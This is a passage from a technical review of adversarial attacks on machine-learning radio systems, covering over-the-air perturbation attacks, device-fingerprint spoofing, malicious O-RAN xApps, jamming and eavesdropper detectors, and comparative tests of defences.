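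This attack was much more conspicuous than the one on FIRE. The perturbation had 52% of the client's power, a signal-to-perturbation ratio of only 3 dB, because one antenna had to influence measurements at 16 antennas. Timing also mattered more than in the FIRE attack, because the perturbation reaches each access point with a different delay. When the attack didn't account for timing, it added 73% less error.

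### One perturbation for many kinds of data

RAFA attacks the preamble, which is the same every time. Chang and colleagues designed Magmaw to disrupt the data that follow, on links where neural networks turn pictures, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols. An attacker can't tell in time which kind of data a transmission carries, which modulation it uses or how the sender has spread the symbols over the subcarriers, so Magmaw searches for patterns that work in all these cases.

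The attacker first trains its own versions of the four kinds of link on public data. A generator network then learns to produce perturbations that disrupt all of them, while the training program randomly changes the modulation, transmission length, subcarrier order, timing and phase. The attacker never sees the target's parameters or output, but it knows that the link uses OFDM and an autoencoder, and which channels are typical between itself and the receiver. Chang and colleagues collected 2,000 examples of such channels by moving the attacker's antenna.

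The target link used two software radios at 2.4 GHz in a space of about 10 by 8 metres, and the attacker was a third radio with one antenna. At signal-to-perturbation ratios between 20 and 10 dB, the Magmaw attack lowered the quality of received pictures by up to 8 dB, which corresponds to a roughly sixfold increase in squared pixel error. It did up to 5.7 dB more damage than an ordinary universal perturbation, and up to 4.9 dB more than one designed to handle only unknown timing and phase. The attack damaged video slightly more than single pictures, because each frame depends on earlier ones and carries over their errors. Gaussian noise did far less damage than Magmaw.

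The attack also worked when a wall blocked the direct path between sender and receiver. It still reduced picture quality by up to 5.9 dB on a link that encrypted the pictures, because encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading the data but does not stop a jammer from damaging it.

Chang and colleagues come closer than Liu and colleagues to an outsider's attack, because they tested unknown networks over the air and did not need to know the exact channel. But their targets are research designs. A conventional link with QPSK and error correction would usually survive noise 10 dB below the signal without losing data, so the results are better evidence of the risk of adopting learned links than of the risk to current phones.

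### Imitating and disguising devices

Radio fingerprinting is supposed to stop an intruder from posing as a trusted device, even if the intruder replays a recording. Restuccia and colleagues tested this with antennas hung from the ceiling of a roughly 200-square-metre office. They trained a neural network to distinguish five radios of the same model that all sent the same Wi-Fi signal. It identified the correct radio 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then tested whether five other radios could pass for the original five.

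When the intruders sent their own signals, the classifier identified them as the intended device 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. When they replayed recordings of the real devices, they succeeded 30% of the time. Restuccia and colleagues attribute this low figure to the channel, but the intruders' hardware also alters a replayed signal.

Their new method, FIRNet, passes the intruder's signal through a short filter before transmission. Each output sample is a weighted sum of the latest input samples,

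y[n] = φ₀x[n] + φ₁x[n−1] + … + φ_M x[n−M]

and the weights φ are complex numbers, so the filter can change both amplitude and phase. The intruder transmits, sees what probability the classifier gives to the intended device and adjusts the weights. With a tight limit on the weights, the classifier took every imitation for the same device. With looser limits, the success rate rose to 79% and then, with 20 weights, to 97%.

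The classifier accepted the imitations more often than it recognised the real devices, so this was a weak fingerprinting system. The intruder had no access to the network's parameters, but it could read the classifier's probabilities, which a real receiver would not reveal. Restuccia and colleagues suggest that an intruder could use acknowledgements instead. These give only a yes or no for each packet, so the intruder would need many more attempts, and a long series of failed logins might expose it.

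An earlier paper with the same title, by Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), contained only white-box attacks on stored signals. The later paper repeats such attacks, including some on recordings of 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft. Only the imitation of the five radios used the testbed.

*Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) tests a way for a device to avoid recognition. A software radio perturbs its own pilots before transmission, and the attack succeeds if the receiver's classifier names the wrong device. The perturbation is computed from that classifier, so the sender needs a copy of it. Yuan and Sahay's work on an eavesdropper that classifies spectrograms shows how much an attack's success depends on knowing the classifier.

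Ma and colleagues never transmitted a perturbation, although they call their attacks practical. They recorded 20 LoRa devices in an office from two metres away. In the most realistic test, the attacker had ten of the devices and a different type of network from the victim's. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 18 dB, the perturbation made a classifier misidentify 81.7% of packets from the other ten devices. Gaussian noise of the same power had almost no effect.

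They also modelled the time an attacker needs to react. A LoRa packet begins with eight identical sequences, and the perturbation started up to a millisecond after the first two. With the settings used here, each sequence lasts about a millisecond, so an attacker would have around five left to disturb. LoRa is therefore an easier target than Wi-Fi, whose preambles last only microseconds, though an attacker would also have to switch from receiving to transmitting in the time available.

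This experiment was far from a radio attack because Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to a processed spectrogram, from which the receiver had already removed most channel effects, rather than to the I/Q samples. A real attacker would have to find a waveform that produces the same pattern after this processing, and such a waveform may not exist. The strongest universal perturbations also made all packets appear to come from one device, which a network operator could easily notice. With ten devices, this limited the success rate to 90%.

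### How the radio tests compare with the simulations

The radio tests confirm that a computed perturbation can still outperform noise after crossing a real channel. Liu and colleagues' results also support Kim and colleagues' simulation finding that knowing the channel helps an attacker more than knowing the signal. Leaving out the channel reduced RAFA's effect in decibels by about 60%. In a simulation at higher power, an attacker who knew the channel but not the client's signal caused a loss of 7.8 dB, about 30% less than the 11.0 dB caused by an attacker who knew both.

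Timing was less of a problem than in the simulations by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, because the radio attackers used patterns that tolerate shifts.

Attacks tested with real radios have had smaller effects than attacks on stored signals, where a perturbation 10 dB below the signal made a modulation classifier worse than guessing, but the targets are too different to compare directly. A simulation by Restuccia and colleagues does allow a direct comparison. Their jamming attack cut a modulation classifier's accuracy to a third without fading but only to about half with fading. Nobody has yet repeated that attack over the air, so the evidence on hostile jamming of modulation classifiers still comes mainly from simulations.

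All the radio tests took place indoors, and the documented distances are a few metres. A "low-power" attack needs little power only if the attacker is close to the receiver, because the signal weakens with distance. In open space, a signal sent from ten times as far away arrives 20 dB weaker. At ten times the client's distance from the base station, RAFA would have to transmit with 7 dB more power than the client, or five times as much, for its signal to arrive 13 dB below the client's.

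These tests also did not include fast movement or a busy network. Chang and colleagues point out that only one Wi-Fi device in an area should transmit at a time, so an attacker could disrupt them one after another. A mobile base station, by contrast, serves many phones at once, and a perturbation would combine with a different mixture of signals on each group of subcarriers. The base station might also respond to poor predictions by switching to a slower, more robust modulation, which would slow the phones' connections without dropping them.

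### Malicious programs in Open RAN

An attacker inside the network avoids most of these obstacles. Such an attack could happen in Open RAN, the multi-vendor design for mobile networks. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) describes its two controllers, one for decisions that can take more than a second and a faster one for those that take between 10 milliseconds and a second. The faster controller runs outside companies' programs, called xApps, some of which use neural networks to choose base station settings. The xApps exchange data through a shared database.

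A malicious xApp could change an entry in this database before another xApp reads it. As in the experiments on stored signals, the perturbation is then a change to the numbers themselves and never crosses a radio channel. The attacker needs permission to run a program and write to the database, but doesn't have to match the phase, time a transmission to the microsecond or stay below a certain transmit power.

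*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) tested such an attack in a laboratory network. Another company's xApp on the same controller attacked an xApp trained on a public dataset to classify interference. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes an earlier testbed attack of this kind. Both the one-step and the iterative gradient method caused wrong classifications and reduced the network's capacity.

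The likelihood of the attack depends on who can install an xApp and what the xApp is allowed to do. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) assumes that the malicious xApp can read and write all the shared data. It cites the industry's security group, which found that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation. It also argues that a malicious xApp costs far less than jamming or setting up a fake base station, and could pass a weak review, as malicious phone apps do. An operator can remove much of this weakness with ordinary access control, for example by letting each xApp write only its own data.

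Access control does not help if a legitimate source sends false data. In *Rogue Cell*, the attacker is an untrusted cell, one of the network's own radio stations, and the target is the xApp that steers phones between cells. The cell is allowed to report to the controller, so the operator has to judge whether its reports are plausible. To do this, *Rogue Cell* uses a neural network trained to detect unusual sequences of reports.

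## Detecting jammers and eavesdroppers from measured signals

A jamming detector is a program that monitors a radio link and raises an alarm when it finds signs of deliberate interference. Most detectors use one or more of four kinds of measurement.

- Signal strength is a single number for the total power received. Nearly every radio reports it.
- Network statistics such as packet loss, retransmissions and delay show how badly the link is suffering.
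- I/Q samples contain everything the receiver picks up, but recording them takes a software-defined radio, and the detector has to process millions of samples per second.
- Channel estimates, which Wi-Fi chips compute anyway, show how interference distorts each subcarrier.

Congestion and weak coverage can look like jamming because all three cause packet loss. At the edge of a network's coverage, a link loses packets because the signal is weak, so high loss despite a strong signal rules out weak coverage. The cause could still be congestion or jamming, because devices transmitting at the same time in a crowded band also raise the received power. I/Q samples can help separate these two, since congestion consists of valid packets from other devices, while many jammers send noise or a plain tone. A reactive jammer is harder to recognise because it stays silent while the channel is idle.

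### Three detectors tested with real radios

For *JamShield*, Panitsas, Yigit and colleagues (2025) set up three PCs, two phones and a Wi-Fi access point in an 80-square-metre laboratory. A software radio acted as a constant, random or reactive jammer in the 2.4 GHz band. Every half second, the researchers collected 40 measurements, including signal strength and packet delay. JamShield keeps the 20 most informative and passes them to one of six standard classifiers.

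JamShield detected 90.3% of the jammed records and raised a false alarm on 3.9% of the others. The paper also gives a "detection rate" of 97.9% without defining it. The lower figure is more trustworthy because it matches the reported miss rate of 9.7%. The researchers ran their tests late at night to avoid interference from neighbouring networks, so the false-alarm rate does not account for congestion, one of the most likely causes of false alarms.

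JamShield switches classifiers when the current one detects too few attacks. In a live network, nobody knows which attacks the classifier has missed. JamShield labels new data by clustering, but the paper does not report how accurate these labels are.

Panitsas, Ofeidis and Tassiulas (2025), in *On-Device Multimodal Federated Learning for Efficient Jamming Detection*, combined network statistics with spectrograms. Their system, FedJam, uses federated learning. Each device trains on its own recordings and sends only the model parameters to a central server, which averages them. The recordings, which could reveal users' identities or locations, stay on the device. The testbed had 16 small computers with software radios, spread over 7 by 10 metres, and a jammer that sent a single tone, pulses or wideband noise.

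FedJam classified half-second samples as free of jamming or as containing one of three types. Its accuracy was 99.2% with the Wi-Fi data divided among 10 simulated devices and 92.6% with 50. When each of the 10 devices had examples of only two of the four classes, accuracy was still 96.4%. Because a quarter of the samples contained no jamming, the false-alarm rate at 99.2% overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 3.2%.

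Most of FedJam's accuracy came from the spectrograms. The best model that used only spectrograms reached 96.0%, while two that used only network statistics reached 46.6% and 58.4%. The better of these two, a version of JamShield, had a harder task here than in its own study because it had to identify the type of jamming. The jammer also avoided shutting the link down completely, which probably left weaker traces in the network statistics.

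*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at factories with hundreds of cheap sensors, where a software radio for each sensor would cost too much. Five Wi-Fi microcontrollers recorded channel estimates for 52 subcarriers about four times a second. The jammer was in a 4 by 5 metre room, 15 metres from the access point. It transmitted constantly, in pulses or in sweeps across the band, using two waveforms and three power levels.

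CITADEL works in two stages. A network with 1,362 parameters, small enough to run on the sensor, checks a window of the last 32 channel estimates for anything suspicious. It passes suspicious windows to larger networks on a nearby computer, which decide whether the cause is jamming. The first stage flagged every window with a familiar type of jamming. It also flagged 8.6% of normal windows, mostly because people were moving around. The second stage reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.4% without missing any of the familiar jamming.

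| | JamShield | FedJam | CITADEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Network statistics and signal strength | Spectrograms and network statistics | Channel estimates |
| Share of data with jamming | 25% | 75% | 68% |
| Main result | 90.3% of jamming detected | 99.2% of samples classified correctly | 100% of familiar jamming detected |
| False alarms | 3.9% | At most 3.2%, judging by the accuracy | 0.4% |
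| Time covered by one input | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Jammer types absent from training | Not tested | Not tested | 15 tested |
| Buildings absent from training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

CITADEL's networks process a window in 14.2 milliseconds, but each window covers eight seconds. Bouferroum and colleagues warn that bursts shorter than 100 milliseconds may not distort a window enough to trigger an alarm. A learning jammer that attacks only selected packets might exploit this. FedJam takes 0.88 seconds in total, mostly to record and prepare the data, and its neural network takes less than 0.04 seconds of that.

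The three results also differ in how strictly the researchers separated training from test data. Measurements taken a moment apart are nearly identical, so the test is easier if the detector was trained on measurements taken just before or after the test examples. Bouferroum and colleagues split their data by time and left gaps between the parts. The other two papers report only the proportions of the split, so this similarity may have raised their scores.

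### Jammers that were not in the training data

An ordinary classifier assigns every signal one of the labels it learned in training, so it may label an unfamiliar kind of jamming "normal". Open-set classification adds the label "unknown", which the detector assigns when an input differs from the training data by more than a set threshold.

CITADEL combines three such measures:

1. **Reconstruction.** Neural networks compress the window to 64 numbers, remove what looks like noise and rebuild the window. They have learned to do this only for familiar data, so an unfamiliar window tends to come out changed. The classifier then assesses the original and the rebuilt version. The score is Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c), where p_c and q_c are the probabilities it gives class c before and after. It is zero if they agree.
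2. **Confidence.** The score is −log Σ exp(z_c / T), where z_c is the classifier's raw output for class c and T is a constant. It is high when no class gets a strong output.
3. **Distance.** The score measures how far the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer are from the average for the nearest class, taking into account how much these outputs normally vary.

The detector scales the three scores and averages them. It also labels a signal "unknown" if the reconstruction score alone is extreme. Bouferroum and colleagues set the thresholds using only familiar data, then tested the detector on 15 kinds of jamming that had a new waveform, new timing or both.

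On average, CITADEL labelled 97.1% of these windows "unknown". It labelled most of the rest as a familiar jammer, which also raises an alarm, so it missed only the roughly 0.3% that it labelled as normal traffic. Nearly all of these misses came from short bursts with a triangular waveform, for which the miss rate was 5%.

Reconstruction alone identified 94.1% of the new jamming as unknown, compared with 57.2% for distance alone and 8.4% for confidence alone. For comparison, Bouferroum and colleagues rebuilt JamShield to use their channel estimates. The rebuilt version caught 99.1% of the familiar jamming but only 44.8% of the new kinds. This comparison tests JamShield's method on a different type of input rather than the original system, but it shows that a detector can do well on familiar jammers and poorly on new ones.

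All 15 new kinds came from the same radio in the same room. In another building, new walls, machines and neighbouring networks also make the data unfamiliar, so an open-set detector could label normal traffic "unknown" and raise constant false alarms. Bouferroum and colleagues expect each new site to need its own calibration. Their normal data included people moving around, but they acknowledge that a real factory would add interference from other networks and metal surfaces that their training data did not fully capture.

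They also tested whether an attacker could hide jamming from CITADEL by perturbing the recorded channel estimates, within limits meant to imitate a real channel. Magmaw, the attack that Chang and colleagues had tested on learned links, got an average of 4.2% of jammed windows past the detector, and 16.3% of windows with sweeping jamming. When they doubled the permitted perturbation, 57.9% of windows with sweeping jamming got through.

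Most of these windows went undetected because the first stage did not pass them to the second. Bouferroum and colleagues argue that this is harmless because jamming strong enough to damage the link would reach the second stage and be detected there. They did not measure damage to the link in this test, so the argument is unproven. An operator with enough computing power could avoid relying on it by sending every window to the second stage. This hardly changed the detection rates when there was no attacker.

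### How many alarms are real

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if jamming is rare. Suppose jamming occurs in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and a detector flags 99% of the jammed intervals and 1% of the others. In 100,000 intervals, it flags 99 of the 100 that are jammed and 999 of the 99,900 that are not. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

In general,

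share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of intervals with jamming. With JamShield's error rates and p = 0.001, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Panitsas and colleagues report 88.5% for their test data, but a quarter of those records contained jamming. At two records per second, a false-alarm rate of 3.9% means about 6,700 false alarms a day.

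CITADEL's lower false-alarm rate would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 20%. Each sensor would still produce about 43 false alarms a day, counting only non-overlapping windows, and a factory with 100 sensors would produce about 4,300.

An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before responding. In the example with 99% detection, requiring two consecutive alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 91%, provided that jamming lasts for both intervals and the errors are independent. Errors caused by congestion would not be independent, because a busy period can last for minutes and cause false alarms throughout. A test on a congested network without jamming would therefore be a better measure of a detector's practical value than another test in a quiet laboratory.

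### Eavesdroppers that transmit

Detecting an eavesdropper would help a sender decide when hiding its signal is worthwhile. Detection is easiest if the eavesdropper transmits. In *Physical Layer Security*, Hoang, Duong and colleagues (2020) simulated an eavesdropper that impersonates a user by copying the pilot signal that the access point uses to identify that user. The access point then sends the user's confidential data to both the user and the eavesdropper.

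When both transmit the pilot, the access point receives

y = a·g_u + b·g_e + n

where g_u and g_e are the channels from the user and the eavesdropper, a and b reflect their transmit powers, and n is noise. Without an attack, the middle term is missing. The eavesdropper therefore tends to raise the received power, and repeating the pilot makes the difference clearer. Hoang and colleagues used the average power and its ratio to the noise as inputs to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of examples.

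With 15 repetitions of the pilot, the simplest version was right 97% of the time when the eavesdropper was as powerful as the user, 87% at half the user's power and 70% at a tenth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each percentage comes from only 30 test points, so 97% means 29 correct answers. The points are also running averages of the same measurements, which makes them less informative than 30 separate attacks.

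To train this classifier, the access point has to simulate attacks, which requires knowing the eavesdropper's typical channel and power. Hoang and colleagues also tried a version trained only on normal signals, much like an open-set detector. Its accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 95%, depending on the settings and the number of repetitions. In one example, it detected about 60% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. A real access point would also have to distinguish attacks from users moving closer, which raises the received power too.

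### Eavesdroppers that only listen

A passive eavesdropper does not transmit, but its receiver still emits a faint signal. To convert a radio wave to a lower frequency, the receiver mixes it with a steady tone from an internal oscillator, and some of this tone leaks out through the antenna. In *Ghostbuster*, Chaman, Wang and colleagues (2018) built a device that looks for these leaks.

1. It tunes to a frequency slightly beside the expected leak, so that its own oscillator doesn't drown it out. The leak's frequency depends on the chip. Some Wi-Fi cards that receive at 2.437 GHz leak at twice that frequency.
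2. It records for up to 1.25 seconds. The leak stays at one frequency while noise spreads over the band, so each doubling of the recording time improves the leak's SNR by 3 dB.
3. It removes other transmissions, which can be 1,000 to 100,000 times as strong as the leak. Two antennas receive a transmission through channels h₁ and h₂. Subtracting (h₁/h₂)y₂ from y₁ cancels the transmission but usually leaves part of the leak, which arrives through different channels.
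4. It counts the remaining tones. No two oscillators have exactly the same frequency, so each receiver produces its own tone.

Ghostbuster uses signal processing rather than a neural network. It counted up to two software radios correctly more than 95% of the time at distances of 1 to 5 metres with other transmissions present, and accuracy fell to 90% with four radios. Wi-Fi cards leak far less. At 1 metre, the count was right 92% of the time with one card and 89% with two.

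A defender can detect an eavesdropper from the count only if they know how many legitimate receivers there are. With three legitimate software radios, Ghostbuster counted too many receivers about 4% of the time. When Chaman and colleagues added an eavesdropper, it counted too few about 8% of the time. Ghostbuster took 30 seconds to process a 1.25-second recording. At that rate, a secure facility running the check continuously with three legitimate radios would get about 120 false alarms a day from the 4% error rate.

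The short range is a greater limitation, since an eavesdropper can receive Wi-Fi from much farther away than 5 metres. Chaman and colleagues suggest placing several detectors around a building or lowering the transmit power so that the signal doesn't travel beyond detection range. Shielding or a circuit that cancels the leak could also defeat the method, although the researchers knew of no ordinary Wi-Fi devices with either.

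*EarFisher* (Shen and Huang, 2021) distinguishes eavesdroppers from legitimate receivers by sending bait traffic over the network and looking for electromagnetic emissions from computer memory. An eavesdropper's computer has to process the bait, so its memory becomes busier. In experiments, EarFisher detected eavesdroppers accurately even with poor signals, heavy normal traffic and emissions from other devices nearby. An eavesdropper could try to mask the response by keeping its memory busy all the time, but Shen and Huang also propose a way to detect this.

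EarFisher should work best against a device that decodes packets as they arrive. A software radio that stores every I/Q sample for later writes data at the same rate with or without bait, so its memory activity might not change. Ghostbuster would be more useful there, because software radios have the strongest oscillator leaks.

### A simulated factory with nearly perfect detection

*ML-Enabled Eavesdropper Detection in Beyond 5G IIoT Networks* (Bartsioka, Bartsiokas and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look much better. In a simulated factory with 18 base stations and 500 users, the best neural network found 98% of the eavesdroppers with no false alarms. It used channel estimates and each user's position and transmit power. A similar network that used only channel estimates found 81%.

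The simulated eavesdroppers send reference signals to the base stations, as legitimate users do, and the base stations compute the channel estimates from these signals. A passive eavesdropper sends no reference signals, so there would be no channel estimate to classify.

Transmit power also identifies the eavesdroppers, because every legitimate user transmits at the same power and every eavesdropper at a higher one. A rule that flags any device above the normal power would find every eavesdropper with no false alarms and no machine learning. Bartsioka and colleagues say eavesdroppers need the higher power to capture signals, but transmitting at higher power does not help a device receive.

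A defender could observe only some of this information. A base station measures received power, which depends on transmit power, distance and obstacles. Several base stations could estimate a device's position and from this its transmit power, but with errors that the simulation leaves out. The device could also report both values, but a malicious one could lie. Even the 81% may depend partly on the extra power, if it makes the channel estimates larger. Position could help too, because the simulation places each eavesdropper between a user and the nearest base station.

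The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. If the test set contained a fifth of the users, each counted once, it included about 65 legitimate users. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of legitimate users on average would flag none of those 65 about 7% of the time. Eavesdroppers also made up 35% of the users, a far higher share than a real factory is likely to have. The 98% therefore measures how well the network finds connected devices that transmit too strongly, in a simulation where many devices do so.

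Simulations of jamming can leave out the difficult cases in a similar way. In *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the signal at a drone as the sum of one jamming signal, one legitimate signal and noise. Their classifier sorts signals into eight types of jamming. The model contains no neighbouring networks, and the classifier has no label for a signal without jamming. The simulation can therefore test how well a classifier distinguishes types of jamming, but not how often it would misclassify a busy channel as jamming.

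## Which defences hold up in comparative tests

Defences for radio classifiers change how the network is trained, clean the signal before classification, or reject signals that look manipulated. Researchers judge them by accuracy on unperturbed signals, called clean accuracy, and by accuracy under attack. A defence helps whoever owns the classifier, including an eavesdropper.

### Adversarial training

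Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average over all training signals of

max_δ L(f(θ, x + δ), y)

where δ can be any perturbation up to a chosen strength. In practice, the training program repeats three steps:

1. It computes a perturbation that raises the current network's loss on a training signal.
2. It computes the loss on the perturbed signal.
3. It adjusts the parameters to lower that loss.

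The method is slow because each adjustment makes the perturbations outdated, so the program has to compute new ones on every pass through the data.

In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) tested this defence on RadioML 2018.01A, using a version of VT-CNN2 and a deeper network, a ResNet. They computed the test perturbations against each network they tested, so the attack on a hardened network took its new parameters into account. The accuracies are low even without an attack because they are averaged over SNRs from −20 to 30 dB.

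| Network and training | No attack | Perturbation at 25 dB | At 20 dB | At 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2, ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2, adversarial at 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet, adversarial at 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |

At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB, adversarial training nearly doubled the ResNet's accuracy under attack but lowered its accuracy on clean signals by 25 percentage points. Against attacks of this strength, the adversarially trained ResNet makes fewer errors overall than the original only if more than about 63% of signals carry a perturbation. For VT-CNN2, the threshold is 29%. With either model, adversarial training would reduce errors for an eavesdropper monitoring a sender who disguises every transmission, but would increase them for a radio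 that rarely meets a jammer.

Training on stronger perturbations did not reliably help. A ResNet trained at 15 dB did slightly worse than the one trained at 20 dB against every attack, including attacks at 15 dB. In a test on the older RadioML data, the hardened network could no longer distinguish QAM16 from QAM64. Maroto and colleagues believe the perturbation was strong enough to turn one into the other, and suggest setting the permitted strength separately for each modulation.

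They also repeated the main test with noise added after the perturbation, at an SNR of 20 dB, because a real attacker's signal picks up noise on its way to the classifier. With this noise, the ordinary ResNet's accuracy under attack rose from 17.7% to 25.1%, while the hardened model's barely changed. The benefit of adversarial training therefore fell from about 15 points to 8.

### Training on noisy copies

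The smoothing theorem guarantees resistance only to very weak perturbations, but training with noise may help against stronger ones. Kim and colleagues added several noisy copies of each signal to the training data of VT-CNN2, at an SNR of 10 dB. With ten copies and noise of standard deviation 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than the original at every perturbation power they tested. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made it more robust to strong perturbations but less robust to weak ones. Adding more copies helped further but made training longer.

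Part of this gain may come from the larger training set rather than from better resistance to attacks. Kim and colleagues point out that the network has more parameters than there are training signals, so extra examples improve it. A comparison with the same number of extra signals from the original source would show how much the noise itself contributes.

### Training on perturbations that fit the channel

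Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, generate the training perturbations with a neural network that knows how the attacker's channel typically behaves, but not its exact state. Their generative adversarial network (GAN) trains this generator against two discriminators, in five steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a perturbation.
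2. The program passes the perturbation through a randomly drawn channel with fading, shadowing and path loss.
3. One discriminator compares the result with Gaussian noise, and another compares it with a gradient-based perturbation that has not crossed a channel.
4. The generator learns to make the classifier fail while both discriminators find its output hard to distinguish from their examples.
5. The defender retrains the classifier on clean signals and the generator's perturbations.

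The generator's attack needed about 3 dB less power than the channel-statistics attack by Kim and colleagues to lower VT-CNN2's accuracy by the same amount. Ordinary adversarial training did little against this new attack, but using the generator as a defence improved accuracy against all the attacks in the test.

The comparison is biased towards the GAN, because the main attacks used perturbations that had passed through a channel and ordinary adversarial training did not. The GAN may therefore have done better mostly because it trained on realistic channels, which a defender could also do with ordinary gradient attacks.

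Sinha and Soysal also tested noisy copies, which improved accuracy at every perturbation power when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.005. They consider this defence impractical because choosing the right noise level requires knowing the attacker's exact channel. That seems too pessimistic, since a defender could choose the level using simulated channels, as their own method does.

### Denoising before classification

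In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method*, Liu and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and clean its input. Their denoiser is adapted from JiT ("Just image Transformers"), an image generator. During training, the program mixes a clean signal x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

and the denoiser learns to recover x. At t = 1 the mixture is the clean signal, and at t = 0 it is pure noise. In use, the denoiser processes each received signal once, as if it were a mixture with t = 0.85, and passes the result to the classifier. A lower value removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal.

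The test used 24 modulations at an SNR of 10 dB and seven kinds of attack. PGD (projected gradient descent), BIM and MIM are iterative gradient attacks. DeepFool and C&W (Carlini–Wagner) look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. NES is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks. The table shows accuracy at the highest strength of each attack. For most attacks, the paper gives only the smallest relative improvement over adversarial training (the baseline), from which one can calculate an upper limit on the baseline's accuracy.

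| Signals | Denoising | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.0% | About 63.5% |
| PGD | 37.1% | At most 30.8% |
| BIM | 35.4% | At most 29.1% |
| MIM | 22.8% | At most 21.9% |
| AutoAttack | 37.8% | At most 26.5% |
| DeepFool | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| C&W | 61.3% | 32.1% |
| NES | 43.0% | At most 33.2% |

Denoising did better in every row, but it damages clean signals. Clean accuracy was 80.4% with the gentlest setting, t = 0.9, more than ten points higher than with the chosen setting. The gentlest setting also did better against DeepFool, C&W and NES, but worse against PGD, BIM and MIM. An operator therefore has to choose a setting without knowing which attack to expect.

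The results for AutoAttack suggest the test was too easy. The suite includes improved versions of PGD, so accuracy should usually be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. But it was higher at every attack strength (46.7% compared with 42.3% at the lowest strength). This could happen if the perturbations were designed for the classifier alone, because an attack that is better at fooling the classifier isn't necessarily better at withstanding a denoiser. DeepFool and C&W perturbations barely cross the boundary between two labels, so even a slight change to the signal can undo them.

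### Compressing the signal

A classifier needs only a little of the information in a signal, and compression may discard the perturbation with the rest. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic tested this with a vector-quantised bottleneck. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns 1,024 I/Q samples into 64 lists of 512 numbers.
2. A quantiser replaces each list with one of 128 learned lists, called codewords, usually one that is close to it. The 64 codeword numbers take up about 1/146 of the space of the original samples.
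3. One version rebuilds the signal from the codewords and passes it to an ordinary classifier. The other classifies the codewords directly.

A small perturbation often moves a list too little to change its codeword, in which case it has no effect on the later steps.

Without an attack, the ordinary classifier was 100% accurate and the one with the built-in quantiser was 99.47% accurate. Under a PGD attack that could change each I or Q value by up to 0.1, their accuracies fell to about 33% and 90%. The version that quantises and rebuilds the signal did slightly better than the built-in quantiser. Rebuilding the signal without quantisation gave only 54%, so the codewords also contribute to the robustness.

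These figures can't be compared directly with those for denoising. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic used only six signal types, including frequency-shift keying and OFDM, which are easy to tell apart, and their signals had little noise. They didn't test adversarial training, so it is unclear whether the bottleneck would outperform it on the same signals.

### Detecting perturbed signals

A receiver can also refuse to classify a suspicious signal. In Kim and colleagues' method, the classifier votes on 20 noisy copies of the signal and abstains if the result is too close. If all the votes go to two labels, at least 15 have to agree for 95% confidence. The paper doesn't report how often the method abstains on clean and on perturbed signals, so it is unknown how well abstaining detects attacks.

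The codewords might also signal an attack. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic measured how many new codewords appeared when they attacked a signal, compared with the changes from the quantiser's own randomness. They did not build a detector from this or measure false alarms. Any such detector would need testing against perturbations designed to avoid it, as would the backdoor detectors that missed new kinds of trigger.

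### When the attacker knows the defence

Suppose a defence D processes the signal before the classifier f. An attacker who ignores the defence looks for a perturbation that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y)

and the researchers then measure the accuracy of f(D(x + δ)). In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and maximises

L(f(D(x + δ)), y)

If the defence contains randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a step has no usable gradient, as when a quantiser picks a codeword, the attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbation. Against a detector, the attacker also limits how suspicious the signal looks.

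A useless defence can look good if it is tested only with perturbations designed before it was added, because perturbations are partly specific to the network they were designed for. In simulations by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, perturbations did far less damage when they were designed for a different type of network. A defender who only replaced one type of network with the other could therefore report a large improvement against the old perturbations, although new ones designed for the replacement network might remove most of that improvement.

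The table compares three defences under PGD. The perturbation in the first row is at 20 dB. In the other two rows, it changes each value by up to 0.1, which corresponds to about 17 dB if the signals have an average power of 1.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Adversarial training in the same test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a ResNet (Maroto and colleagues) | 36.1%, undefended 60.8% | 32.5%, undefended 17.7% | This is the method tested | Yes, PGD on the hardened network |
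| Denoising (Liu and colleagues) | 70.0% | 42.3% | About 63.5% clean, at most 35.1% under attack | None reported |
| Built-in quantiser (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic) | 99.5%, undefended 100% | About 90%, undefended about 33% | Not tested | Partly |

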